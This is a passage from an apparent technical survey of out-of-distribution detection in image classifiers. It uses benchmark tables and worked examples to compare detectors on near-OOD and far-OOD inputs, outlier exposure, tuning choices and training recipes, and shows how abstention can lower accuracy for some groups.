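| Textures (far) | 90.94 | 89.20 | 98.34 | 97.88 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 92.73 | 91.96 | 92.13 | 92.75 |

Most of the near-OOD gain comes from SSB-hard. With ViT-B/16, the gain on NINCO is only 0.4 points, which is smaller than the loss on any of the three far-OOD sets. A team using that combination would benefit from PLUS only if most of its OOD inputs were near-OOD.

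Many of the losses are on Textures. With ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, half of the 18 detectors got worse on it. With these classifiers, z alone has an AUROC of only 74% to 78% on Textures, compared with about 89% on iNaturalist. Shin and Kim suggest that a close-up of a surface deviates little within the predicted class's subspace because it contains no object.

Adding a score z taken from internal features to an existing score can reverse a correct ranking. Suppose the combined score is the existing score plus half of z, with both measured in standard deviations from average. A picture of cracked paint that scores 3 on the existing score and −0.5 on z has a combined score of 2.75. A worn moth of a known species that scores 2.5 and 1 has a combined score of 3. The existing score correctly ranks the paint as more unusual, but the combined score ranks the moth higher.

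With MDS++ on ResNet-50, 16 random directions gave no near-OOD improvement, and a single covariance matrix for all classes gave almost none. The autoencoder is less essential. Choosing each class's directions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gave a smaller gain than the autoencoder on ResNet-50 but a slightly larger one on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

Shin and Kim also checked whether any second detector would help as much as z. On ResNet-50, adding z raised near-OOD AUROC by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 1.9 for adding one of six strong detectors. Adding z to pairs of detectors that were already combined raised near-OOD AUROC in all 714 cases.

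Some combinations are not worth using despite the consistent gain. With ViT-B/16, PLUS raises ASH from 53.2% to 70.5% on near-OOD inputs, but that is still 3 points below the plain softmax response.

### Is the trade-off inevitable?

For each kind of OOD input, a detector gets the highest possible AUROC by ranking inputs by how much more common they are among in-distribution inputs than among OOD inputs of that kind. The best ranking usually differs between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, so a single score is unlikely to be the best possible for both. But a detector that is far from the best ranking for both can still improve on both.

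A small example shows the difference. Suppose that every picture falls into one of three types:

| | Ordinary | Odd background | Odd markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known moths | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Unknown moths (near-OOD) | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Other objects (far-OOD) | 10% | 80% | 10% |

A detector that flags odd backgrounds but treats odd markings as ordinary has an AUROC of 48.5% on unknown moths and 86.0% on other objects. Ranking odd markings as most suspicious and odd backgrounds second raises these to 71.8% and 89.6%. Ranking odd backgrounds first and odd markings second gives 68.3% and 90.4%. Both rankings beat the first detector on both kinds of input, but putting backgrounds first trades some performance on moths for a small gain on other objects.

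Some current detectors improve on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, while others improve on one and do worse on the other. With ResNet-50, ViM does worse than the softmax response on near-OOD inputs, but ViM with PLUS does better than it on all five test sets. If the softmax response also uses PLUS, the trade-off returns, with the softmax response 1.9 points better on near-OOD inputs and 5.2 points worse on far-OOD inputs. Across the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1K, near-OOD improvements tended to come with larger far-OOD improvements.

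The weight on z also matters. Shin and Kim fixed it at 0.5 in advance. When they varied it with MDS++ as the existing detector, far-OOD performance usually peaked at a weight of about 0.25 and then declined, while near-OOD performance kept rising to about 0.5 or beyond. A small weight can therefore improve detection of both kinds of input for most classifiers, and part of the far-OOD loss comes from raising the weight past the far-OOD peak.

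Rakotoarivony combines several feature-based and output-based scores with activation shaping and reports the best results on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs with BiT, though these results appear only in a chart. Rakotoarivony also offers a proof that multiplying scores separates in-distribution from OOD inputs at least as well as the best single score. The proof measures separation by the difference between the two groups' average scores. Multiplying a score by ten makes that difference ten times larger without changing any ranking, so the proof does not guarantee a higher AUROC. In the paper's tests, adding one more score to the combination lowered the average from 94.28% to 93.67%.

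With a vision transformer, the combination's lead also comes from a single test set, Textures. It averages 94.28%, against 94.16% for VRA, a simpler activation-shaping method. It scores 2.1 points higher than VRA on Textures but lower on iNaturalist, Places and SUN, a collection of scene photographs.

Results on plankton reverse several of the patterns seen on ImageNet. Han and colleagues trained nine network designs on 54 categories of plankton from Daya Bay in China. Their near-OOD set contains 26 other categories of plankton. One far-OOD set contains bubbles, particles and fragments from the same bay, and the other contains seven general picture collections. The AUROCs below are for the network on which each detector did best:

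| Detector | Other plankton (near) | Bubbles and particles (far) | Unrelated pictures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 94.41 | 93.54 | 87.58 |
| Energy | 94.73 | 87.53 | 94.05 |
| ASH | 91.86 | 91.89 | 74.20 |
| KNN | 94.85 | 95.17 | 98.13 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.40 | 96.67 | 99.98 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 94.46 | 94.06 | 98.61 |
| ViM | 96.26 | 97.57 | 99.97 |

ViM has the highest near-OOD score of the 22 detectors in the study, but with ResNet-50 on ImageNet it scores below the softmax response on near-OOD inputs. ASH scored highest on far-OOD inputs in that ImageNet test but has the lowest score in this table on the unrelated pictures. Energy does better on unknown plankton than on bubbles. The relative Mahalanobis distance again improves near-OOD detection but worsens far-OOD detection.

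Han and colleagues used the test results to choose the best network for each detector, separately for near-OOD and far-OOD. Energy's near-OOD figure, for example, comes from a convolutional network, and its far-OOD figures come from a transformer. A survey runs only one network, so its scores would probably be lower, and the detectors might rank differently.

### Does feature distance answer the wrong question?

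Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because a distance score measures whether a picture's features are unusual, not whether the picture belongs to an unknown class. They identify two sources of error: the features may not distinguish known from unknown pictures at all, or irrelevant features may outweigh useful ones in the distance calculation.

To measure the second, they used the OOD pictures, which a detector would not have in practice, to find a small set of feature directions (between 32 and 256) that worked best for the Mahalanobis detector on each test set. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But with one vision transformer, the directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD, a set of difficult unknown classes, made detection much worse on Textures and iNaturalist. This is direct evidence of a trade-off between kinds of OOD input, at least for a detector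 that uses one fixed set of directions.

They also tested ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, which are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using only training pictures. With vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD, neither did noticeably better than the plain Mahalanobis distance, and some results were worse. Adding the standardized Mahalanobis score to the softmax response helped some classifiers on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

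Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of ResNet-50's features with one that treats all directions alike. As they did, their description of the training features fit in-distribution images less accurately, but detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved.

For the first source of error, they trained a linear classifier on features from known and OOD pictures and treated its remaining error as irreducible. Even with a very large model, ViT-G/14, this error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. "Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can separate two groups only with a flat boundary. A detector such as PLUS, which measures distance differently for each predicted class, could in principle find differences that a linear classifier misses.

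PLUS also partly addresses the problem of irrelevant features, because it selects useful directions using only the training classes. Its small gains on NINCO suggest that much of the problem remains. It cannot help the classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks when a dog has the same features as a cat, because both get the same predicted class and the same z. To flag such dogs, the network would have to learn features that its training task did not require.

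## Detectors fitted or tuned to chosen outliers

One way to make a network learn such features is to train it on sample OOD pictures, called outliers. Developers also use outliers to choose a detector's settings. In both cases, the detector gets better at flagging inputs like the chosen outliers but may get worse at flagging other OOD inputs.

### The best detector for a given mixture

Let p_in(x) be the probability of input x among in-distribution inputs, and p_out(x) its probability among OOD inputs. The best possible detector flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio:

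r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

This follows from a theorem Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933. No detector catches more OOD inputs than a threshold on r(x) that flags the same share of in-distribution inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because this holds for every share, the ratio also gives the best AUROC and FPR95.

If a share w of the OOD inputs is hard to detect and the rest is easy, the ratio for the mixture is

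r(x) = w · r_hard(x) + (1 − w) · r_easy(x)

The best ranking for the mixture is therefore a compromise that depends on w, and it may be poor for one of the two groups. An example with only three possible inputs makes this concrete:

| Input | In-distribution | Hard outliers | Easy outliers | r_hard | r_easy | r for an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
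| b | 10% | 50% | 0% | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| c | 10% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If the operator can accept false alarms on 10% of in-distribution inputs, the detector can flag b or c, but not both. Flagging b catches half of the hard outliers and none of the easy ones, for an average detection rate of 25%. Switching to c raises the average to 50%, because it catches all of the easy outliers, but it misses all of the hard ones. The switch improves the average as long as hard outliers make up less than two thirds of the total.

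The conflict comes from the limit on false alarms. With a limit of 20%, the detector could flag both b and c, catching half of the hard outliers and all of the easy ones. AUROC covers every limit, so it makes the loss look smaller. If the detector ranks c as most suspicious, then b, then a, its AUROC on hard outliers is 62.5%. Ranking b ahead of c raises this only to 67.5%, but at the 10% limit it raises the share of hard outliers caught from zero to half.

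In-distribution data gives no basis for choosing between b and c, because both are equally rare there. Even a detector built without outliers depends on an assumption about them. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that ranking inputs by p_in(x) alone is optimal if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over all possible inputs. This assumption is odd for pictures. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove that ranking pictures by their exact probability density is equivalent to training an ideal classifier to separate in-distribution pictures from uniform noise. They see little reason to expect such a classifier to recognize photographs of unknown classes as OOD.

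*FLatS* (2023) argues that most distance-based detectors make the same assumption, and gives an example where it fails. The example's figures are consistent with in-distribution values and outliers that are both centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 respectively. The value 0 is then the most typical in-distribution value, but is ten times as common among outliers. Saghir's OOD texts may be a real case of this failure, since they had a tighter spread than the in-distribution texts and scored as more typical.

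### Limits on any single detector

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that if a detector reduces each input to one number and different inputs can share a score, some OOD distributions produce the same distribution of scores as the in-distribution inputs. In the three-input example, a detector that ranks inputs by p_in(x) gives b and c the same score. Outliers that are input a 80% of the time and input b 20% of the time then have the same score distribution as in-distribution inputs, so the detector flags them no more often than it flags in-distribution inputs. The proof does not establish how likely an operator is to meet such outliers.

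Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask what a detector can learn from in-distribution examples alone. Without restrictions, so many OOD distributions are compatible with a given training set that there may be no single detector that does well on all of them. Guaranteeing that in-distribution and OOD inputs never overlap does not solve this problem.

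If in-distribution and OOD inputs are guaranteed to be at least some minimum distance apart, a detector can accept every input within that distance of a training example and flag everything else, much as a nearest-neighbour detector does. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows, though the number of examples needed may have no fixed limit. In a moth survey, this guarantee might cover leaves, but not unknown species that can look almost exactly like known ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) likewise finds that no learning guarantee holds for all distributions, whether the measure is the error rate or AUROC.

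These results concern ideal detectors and worst cases, so they do not imply that an existing detector that beats another on one kind of outlier will lose to it on a different kind. Existing detectors may be good or bad at several kinds at once. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty by how well they detected near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 for CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.74 for models that estimate age from photographs of faces.

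### Outlier exposure

An operator rarely knows p_out(x), so developers use stand-ins for it. Outlier exposure trains the classifier on a large set of outliers along with the known classes. The training loss has two parts:

loss = average of −log p_y over known pictures + λ · average of −(log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K over outliers

Here p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The first part is the usual training loss. The second is lowest when the classifier gives all K classes equal probability, so training lowers the softmax response on outliers. The detector uses the softmax response as its score.

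Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what this training produces with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Let q(x) be the probability that x is a known picture and not a training outlier, and let m(x) be the softmax response of an ideal classifier trained only on known pictures. The new softmax response is

s(x) = q(x) · (m(x) − 1/K) + 1/K

Suppose a classifier of ten moth species trains with leaves as outliers. The values of q and m below are invented to show how the formula works:

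| Picture | q | m (without outliers) | s (with leaf outliers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known moth, plain background | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Known moth on a leaf | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Unknown moth | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Leaf | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Outlier exposure raises AUROC on leaves from 0% to 100% but lowers it on unknown moths from 100% to 50%. The unknown moth's score hardly changes, but the known moth on a leaf scores lower because the picture resembles the training outliers.

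If the outliers in use match those in training, q(x) alone is the optimal score, and the factor that contains m(x) makes the ranking worse. However, that factor also makes the detector less dependent on a match. Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested a separate classifier for telling known pictures from outliers, and an extra "background" class for outliers. When they trained these methods in the same way, all performed about as well as outlier exposure. The choice of outliers may therefore matter more than the choice among these methods.

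Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure on three of their benchmarks. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes. For ImageNet-200, they came from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that the classifier does not learn.

| Training data | Near-OOD, softmax response | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, softmax response | Far-OOD, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
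| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure raises near-OOD AUROC by 1.5 points and lowers far-OOD AUROC by 1.1. Both changes are much larger than the variation between training runs. Outlier exposure improves the average only if near-OOD inputs make up more than about 43% of the total. The average rises by 0.2 points if the near and far groups count equally, but falls by less than 0.1 if each of the five test sets counts equally. MCD, which trains on the same outliers, shows a similar pattern, with a near-OOD gain of 0.3 points and a far-OOD loss of 1.2.

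Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when they resemble the OOD test inputs. On CIFAR-100, for example, the training outliers are similar to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. Outlier exposure has the best near-OOD result in the benchmark, but KNN, which uses no training outliers, does better on far-OOD inputs, at 82.40%.

The near-OOD gain on ImageNet-200 may overstate how well outlier exposure works on new classes. The training outliers and the test sets share no class labels, but many SSB-hard images show objects from ImageNet-1K classes despite their labels. Most of those classes are among the 800 that supply the outliers, so the classifier has probably learned to reject many of these objects. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K, partly because they could hardly find outliers that do not overlap with the test sets.

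### Settings chosen on sample outliers

Most post-hoc detectors have settings, such as ODIN's temperature or the cap in ReAct, and developers usually choose them by testing on outliers. This choice can create the same trade-off as training. In the earlier example with 100 moth species, a developer who tuned the temperature on leaves would set it very high, and the detector would do no better than chance on unknown moths.

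Galil and colleagues chose ODIN's settings by mean AUROC over all severity levels and used the same settings for every classifier. Settings chosen this way can improve detection at most levels but worsen it at one, so some of the losses they found with ODIN may come from the shared settings rather than the method itself. Tuning ODIN separately for each classifier and level would show how many of these losses remain.

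Zhang and colleagues use separate validation images to avoid tuning detectors on the test images, as some earlier papers did. For ImageNet-1K, the validation outliers come from OpenImage-O, and the benchmark's automatic search keeps the setting with the highest AUROC. The rest of OpenImage-O is one of the far-OOD test sets, so the search favours settings that work well on far-OOD inputs, regardless of how they perform on SSB-hard and NINCO.

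The CIFAR benchmarks take their validation outliers from 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD source. ODIN still did worse than the softmax response on near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-10, so the tuning data cannot explain every near-OOD loss. Repeating the ImageNet search with some of the NINCO pictures as validation outliers, and testing on the rest, would measure how much the choice of outliers matters.

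A detector fitted to hard inputs can also fall behind on easy ones. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) fitted a Mahalanobis detector to separate clean ImageNet pictures from pictures with added faults, such as blur or noise. They trained it on faults at the second of five severity levels. The faulty pictures still show known classes, so they are in-distribution as defined here, but the experiment tests the same effect. More severe faults are easier to detect, whereas ImageNet classes at higher severity levels are harder to detect.

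At severity two, the Mahalanobis detector was the best of 18 methods. At severity three, two methods that combine the predictions of several networks or output layers overtook it. At severities four and five, it did worse than the baseline, an ordinary classifier's own uncertainty score. Its AUROC kept rising with severity, but less than the other methods' did. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that what it learned at severity two did not carry over well to stronger faults. They chart the results without giving a mean over the five severities, so it is unclear whether the detector or the baseline was better on average.

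### Detectors tuned to one training recipe

Researchers also tune detectors to the classifier on which they develop them. Krumpl and colleagues tested detectors on ResNet-50s trained in different ways. The pairing of classifier and detector accounted for about a fifth of the variation in AUROC, and the interaction between that pairing and the kind of OOD input accounted for another 9%. A detector that improves on far-OOD inputs but does worse on near-OOD inputs with one training recipe may therefore show a different pattern with another.

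The recipes included training on distorted or blended pictures, training on deliberately misleading inputs, and learning features without class labels. Several recipes that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of pictures, also narrow the range of the network's features and make the highest logits more alike. ReAct and SCALE rely on unusually large feature values, so such recipes can remove the differences these detectors use. GRAM, which checks whether features vary together as they do on training pictures, was less sensitive to the recipe, and its AUROC was on average only 1.7 points lower than on the standard ResNet-50. But SCALE had a better average rank than GRAM (5.15 against 6.54), so a detector that varies more between recipes can be the better choice for many of them.

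Results from Zhang and colleagues on ImageNet-200 include a case where a different recipe reverses the overall order of two detectors. RegMixup adds blends of two pictures to the training data. The table compares it with standard training:

| Training recipe | Softmax response, near | ASH, near | Softmax response, far | ASH, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.34 | 82.38 | 90.13 | 93.90 |
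| RegMixup | 84.13 | 79.38 | 90.81 | 92.74 |

With standard training, ASH beats the softmax response by an average of 1.9 points across the five test sets. With RegMixup, it trails by 0.7 points, because its deficit on near-OOD sets grows from 1.0 to 4.8 points and its lead on far-OOD sets halves. On ImageNet-1K, however, ASH stays ahead on both near-OOD and far-OOD sets with RegMixup.

A more accurate classifier does not necessarily make detection easier either. Galil and colleagues found that accuracy was the best predictor of detection at most severity levels, but they compared many architectures and used the softmax response. Among the ResNet-50s that Krumpl and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 for models up to the standard model's accuracy of about 76%, and −0.08 for more accurate models. A team that retrains its classifier for higher accuracy should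 therefore test its detectors again, even if the architecture and known classes stay the same.

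## Which in-distribution inputs get rejected

When their thresholds are set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, two detectors can reject a different 5%. One may mostly reject pictures that the classifier would have misclassified, while another may reject correctly classified pictures, many members of a rare class, or many pictures of one group of people. All these rejections count equally in AUROC and the miss rate, so a new detector can have a better average but reject inputs that the older one correctly accepted.

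### Correctly classified and misclassified pictures

Krumpl and colleagues split the in-distribution test pictures into those that the classifier named correctly and those that it got wrong, and compared each part with OOD pictures. They also measured how well each detector separates the two parts from each other. The AUROCs below summarize 56 versions of ResNet-50 and four types of OOD input:

| Detector | Correct vs. OOD | Misclassified vs. OOD | Correct vs. misclassified |
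|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

Replacing the softmax response with KNN lowers the detector's performance by 1.6 points on correctly classified pictures and raises it by 16.3 points on misclassified ones. It also makes the detector much worse at flagging the classifier's mistakes, with AUROC falling from 84.75% to 63.15%. GRAM gives correctly classified and misclassified pictures similar scores, so it detects mistakes no better than chance.

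The correctly classified pictures are a proper subgroup for this comparison, because the classifier alone determines which pictures belong to it. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the weighted-mean identity gives

AUROC(known vs. OOD) = a · AUROC(correct vs. OOD) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified vs. OOD)

At the standard ResNet-50's accuracy of about 76%, this comes to 85.2% for the softmax response and 87.9% for KNN. KNN's whole lead therefore comes from accepting more of the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. If the AUROCs in the table stayed the same, KNN would lead only if the classifier mislabeled more than about 9% of known pictures, and at 95% accuracy the softmax response would lead by 0.7 points. The AUROCs would actually change with the classifier, but a ranking from ImageNet may well not hold for an accurate classifier with a few easy classes.

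Most detectors do worse on misclassified pictures. Krumpl and colleagues found a gap of roughly 10 points across all 21 detectors, largest for scores that use only the classifier's outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) also reports a gap on CIFAR-10. For four detectors, FPR95 was between 11% and 37% when the in-distribution pictures were correctly classified, and between 39% and 85% when they were misclassified.

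Their own detector, AbeT, depends on this resemblance. During training, the network learns a separate temperature for each input, which lowers its confidence on training pictures it gets wrong. Those pictures stand in for OOD inputs, and the method fails when there are too few of them. With a network trained on handwritten digits, AUROC on Textures was 95.5% when training accuracy was 88%. After five more passes through the training data, accuracy was 98% and AUROC had fallen to 7.9%.

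### Is rejecting a misclassified picture an error?

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ranking of two detectors can reverse depending on whether misclassified pictures count as in-distribution. It compares the softmax response with GradNorm, which scores a picture by the size of the gradients that a training loss produces in the network. On ResNet-50, with four common OOD test sets, the softmax response had an FPR95 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation pictures counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

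The reversal can be so large because misclassified images lower the threshold, as worn specimens did in the earlier moth example. ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of the validation images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the whole set has to accept most of them, and it also lets in many OOD images. Misclassified images lower GradNorm's threshold less if its scores depend less on whether the classifier is right.

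Zhu and colleagues argue that a wrong answer can do harm whether or not the object belongs to a known class. In their view, the detector should reject every picture that the classifier gets wrong, and the usual evaluation penalizes it for doing so. They propose a different error rate:

error rate = (correctly classified pictures rejected + all other pictures accepted) / all pictures

The study tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% or 99% of the correctly classified training pictures. Four of the eight test sets contain unknown classes, and the other four contain known classes, including corrupted and restyled pictures. No detector consistently beat the softmax response by a significant margin. On VGG19, an older convolutional network, the softmax response had the lowest average error rate at the 99% threshold, at 31.83%, compared with 33.70% for ReAct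 and 68.34% for ViM. At the 95% threshold, ReAct was slightly better, at 21.19% compared with 21.84% for the softmax response.

Krumpl and colleagues disagree. They argue that a good detector should do well on both correctly classified and misclassified pictures, because its score should reflect a change in the inputs and not just the classifier's chance of being wrong. By that standard, GRAM's near-identical results on the two groups are a strength, and the softmax response's 23-point drop is a defect.

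The two standards can reverse the order of the same detectors. Under the standard of Zhu and colleagues, a detector has to separate correct pictures from a mixture of OOD and misclassified ones. If OOD pictures make up a share v of that mixture,

AUROC(correct vs. rest) = v · AUROC(correct vs. OOD) + (1 − v) · AUROC(correct vs. misclassified)

Suppose that known and OOD pictures are equally common and the classifier names 76% of the known ones correctly, so that v is about 81%. The AUROCs from Krumpl and colleagues then combine as follows:

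| Detector | Known vs. OOD | Correct vs. rest |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 85.2 | 89.6 |
| KNN | 87.9 | 84.1 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 82.0 |

The best detector by one standard is the worst by the other. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) shows that this can happen in principle and argues that any single measure covers only one of the two abilities. KNN cannot beat the softmax response in the right-hand column at any v, because it is lower on both components.

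Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, measured both standards directly. Their test set has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which they checked by hand to remove known objects. The table gives average AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks, for this set and for OpenImage-O:

| Score | OpenImage-O, known vs. OOD | OpenImage-O, correct vs. rest | ImageNet-OOD, known vs. OOD | ImageNet-OOD, correct vs. rest |
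|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 84.6 | 90.0 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 89.2 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 88.7 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 88.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |

On OpenImage-O, the four scores rank in exactly opposite order under the two standards. On ImageNet-OOD, the newer scores are barely better at detecting unknown classes, and they are still worse at separating correct answers from the rest.

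Yang and colleagues compared how the maximum logit and the softmax response rank individual pictures, to find the source of the maximum logit's 0.7-point gain on ImageNet-OOD. The two scores ranked the OOD pictures almost identically, and the softmax response ranked correctly classified pictures slightly higher. The maximum logit did better overall only because it ranked misclassified known pictures higher. This fits how the score works, since the maximum logit does not fall when a second class scores almost as high, as often happens in pictures the classifier gets wrong. Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors in general improve on benchmarks by accepting misclassified pictures. Their comparison supports this for the maximum logit, but ASH's much larger gain on OpenImage-O would need a separate analysis.

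The right standard depends on whether the operator mainly wants to avoid wrong names or to find new classes. A survey that needs both can use two scores with separate thresholds, one for unknown species and one for doubtful names.

Known classes in an unfamiliar style, such as a sketch of a dog, raise the same problem. When Yang and colleagues compared sketches of known objects with photographs of unknown ones, every detector did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 46.4% for the softmax response, 31.8% for ViM and 26.3% for KNN. In another example, the classifier still recognized a zoomed-in photograph of an ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM scored it above only 61.6% of the unknown objects, compared with 99% for the original photograph. Zhang and colleagues consider such rejections undesirable, because a person would not call an oddly drawn dog unknown and because they waste the classifier's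 ability to recognize it. When they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the in-distribution set, most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. MOS, which first sorts the classes into broader groups, lost the least, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. The softmax response fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, below GradNorm, which fell from 72.96% to 62.70%. Misclassification probably explains part of that reversal, since the classifier named only 54% of the enlarged in-distribution set correctly.

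### Abstention and the accuracy of groups

Rejecting low-confidence pictures removes more wrong answers than right ones on average, but for some groups it can do the opposite. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. They measured accuracy on the answered inputs as the share answered (coverage) fell from 100%.

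In each of the five datasets, the correct label usually occurs with some irrelevant attribute. A classifier can learn to rely on that attribute, and then it does poorly on inputs that break the pattern. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, because a tube is the common treatment. A classifier that looks for the tube will miss patients who have fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed or treated.

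Each combination of label and attribute is one group, and the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (face photographs) | hair colour | gender | falls |
| Waterbirds (bird pictures) | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | mixed |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | fluid around the lung | support device | mixed |
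| CivilComments (online comments) | toxicity | mention of Christianity | mixed |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | whether one sentence follows from the other | negation words | rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell, so the more confident the classifier was about pictures in that group, the more likely it was to be wrong. On the three mixed datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose slightly at some coverages and fell at others.

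On MultiNLI, a group can improve and still fall further behind. Reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Abstention cut the next-worst group's error rate by more than three quarters, but the worst group's by less than a third.

Jones and colleagues used the softmax response as the confidence score and found similar results with Monte Carlo dropout. They tested only known labels, but an OOD detector that thresholds the softmax response applies the same rule to in-distribution inputs, so it will accept the same confident mistakes.

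### An example with normal margins

The margin of an answer is its confidence if the answer is right, and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. For a classifier with two classes, Jones and colleagues define confidence as

confidence = ½ · log( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the probability of the predicted class. Confidence is 0 when p is 50%. With a threshold of t, the classifier gives right answers on inputs with a margin of at least t, gives wrong answers on those with a margin of −t or less, and abstains on everything in between.

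Suppose that 90% of inputs belong to a large group whose margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The other 10% belong to a small group with mean −0.5 and the same variance. The classifier does not know which group an input belongs to. For 100,000 inputs, a threshold of 1 has the following effect:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
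| Large group, no threshold | 75,721 | 14,279 | 0 | 84.1% |
| Large group, threshold 1 | 45,000 | 2,048 | 42,952 | 95.6% |
| Small group, no threshold | 3,085 | 6,915 | 0 | 30.9% |
| Small group, threshold 1 | 668 | 3,085 | 6,247 | 17.8% |

Abstention raises overall accuracy on answered inputs from 78.8% to 89.9% but lowers the small group's accuracy from 30.9% to 17.8%. The small group makes up only 10% of the inputs, yet its share of all wrong answers rises from a third to 60%. The model also answers a smaller share of the small group's inputs, 37.5% compared with 52.3% for the large group.

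The calculation behind this is short. For normal margins with mean m and variance 1, the odds that an answer with confidence c is right are

e^(2mc)

In the large group, answers with confidence 1 are right 88% of the time, and answers with confidence 2 are right 98% of the time. In the small group, they are right 27% and 12% of the time. Raising the threshold keeps only the most confident answers, which are the most accurate in the large group but the least accurate in the small group.

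### When abstention helps a group and when it hurts

Jones and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. It requires the group's margins to have a symmetric distribution that is also left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function is concave up to the mean. Normal and uniform distributions meet this condition, as does a symmetric mixture of two normal distributions, even if it has two peaks. For such a group, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy if at least half of the group's answers were right to begin with, and steadily decreases it otherwise.

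The theorem also extends to some skewed distributions. If accuracy rises steadily for the symmetric version of a distribution, it also rises steadily when the distribution is skewed towards positive margins. The same holds for a steady fall in accuracy and a skew towards negative margins.

CelebA is consistent with the theorem, since the worst group's accuracy starts below 50% and falls as coverage shrinks. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group's accuracy starts above 50%, but its margins are skewed towards wrong answers, so the theorem does not apply. Its accuracy on those datasets first rises and then falls. An operator therefore cannot assume that abstention is safe for a group just because the classifier gets more than half of that group's cases right.

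A group's accuracy can also rise less than it would if abstention ignored groups. To measure this, Jones and colleagues construct a reference that keeps the same total number of right and wrong answers as the real classifier, but picks them at random across all groups. In the example above, the reference would keep 58% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones in each group. The small group's accuracy would then be 51.6%, compared with 17.8% for the real classifier.

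With a mean margin of 0.5, the small group's accuracy no longer falls but rises from 69.1% to 82.2% at a threshold of 1, still below the reference's 89.3%. Jones and colleagues prove that the worse group stays below the reference at every threshold if the two groups' margins have the same log-concave distribution, with the worse group's shifted lower. On the chest X-rays, the worst group's margins looked roughly like a shifted version of the average, and the real classifier did clearly worse than the reference at all thresholds.

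They also give a condition that the worst group must meet to do at least as well as the reference at every threshold. It applies when all groups start above 50% accuracy:

(others' density at margin 0) / (worst group's density at margin 0) ≤ (others' error rate) / (worst group's error rate)

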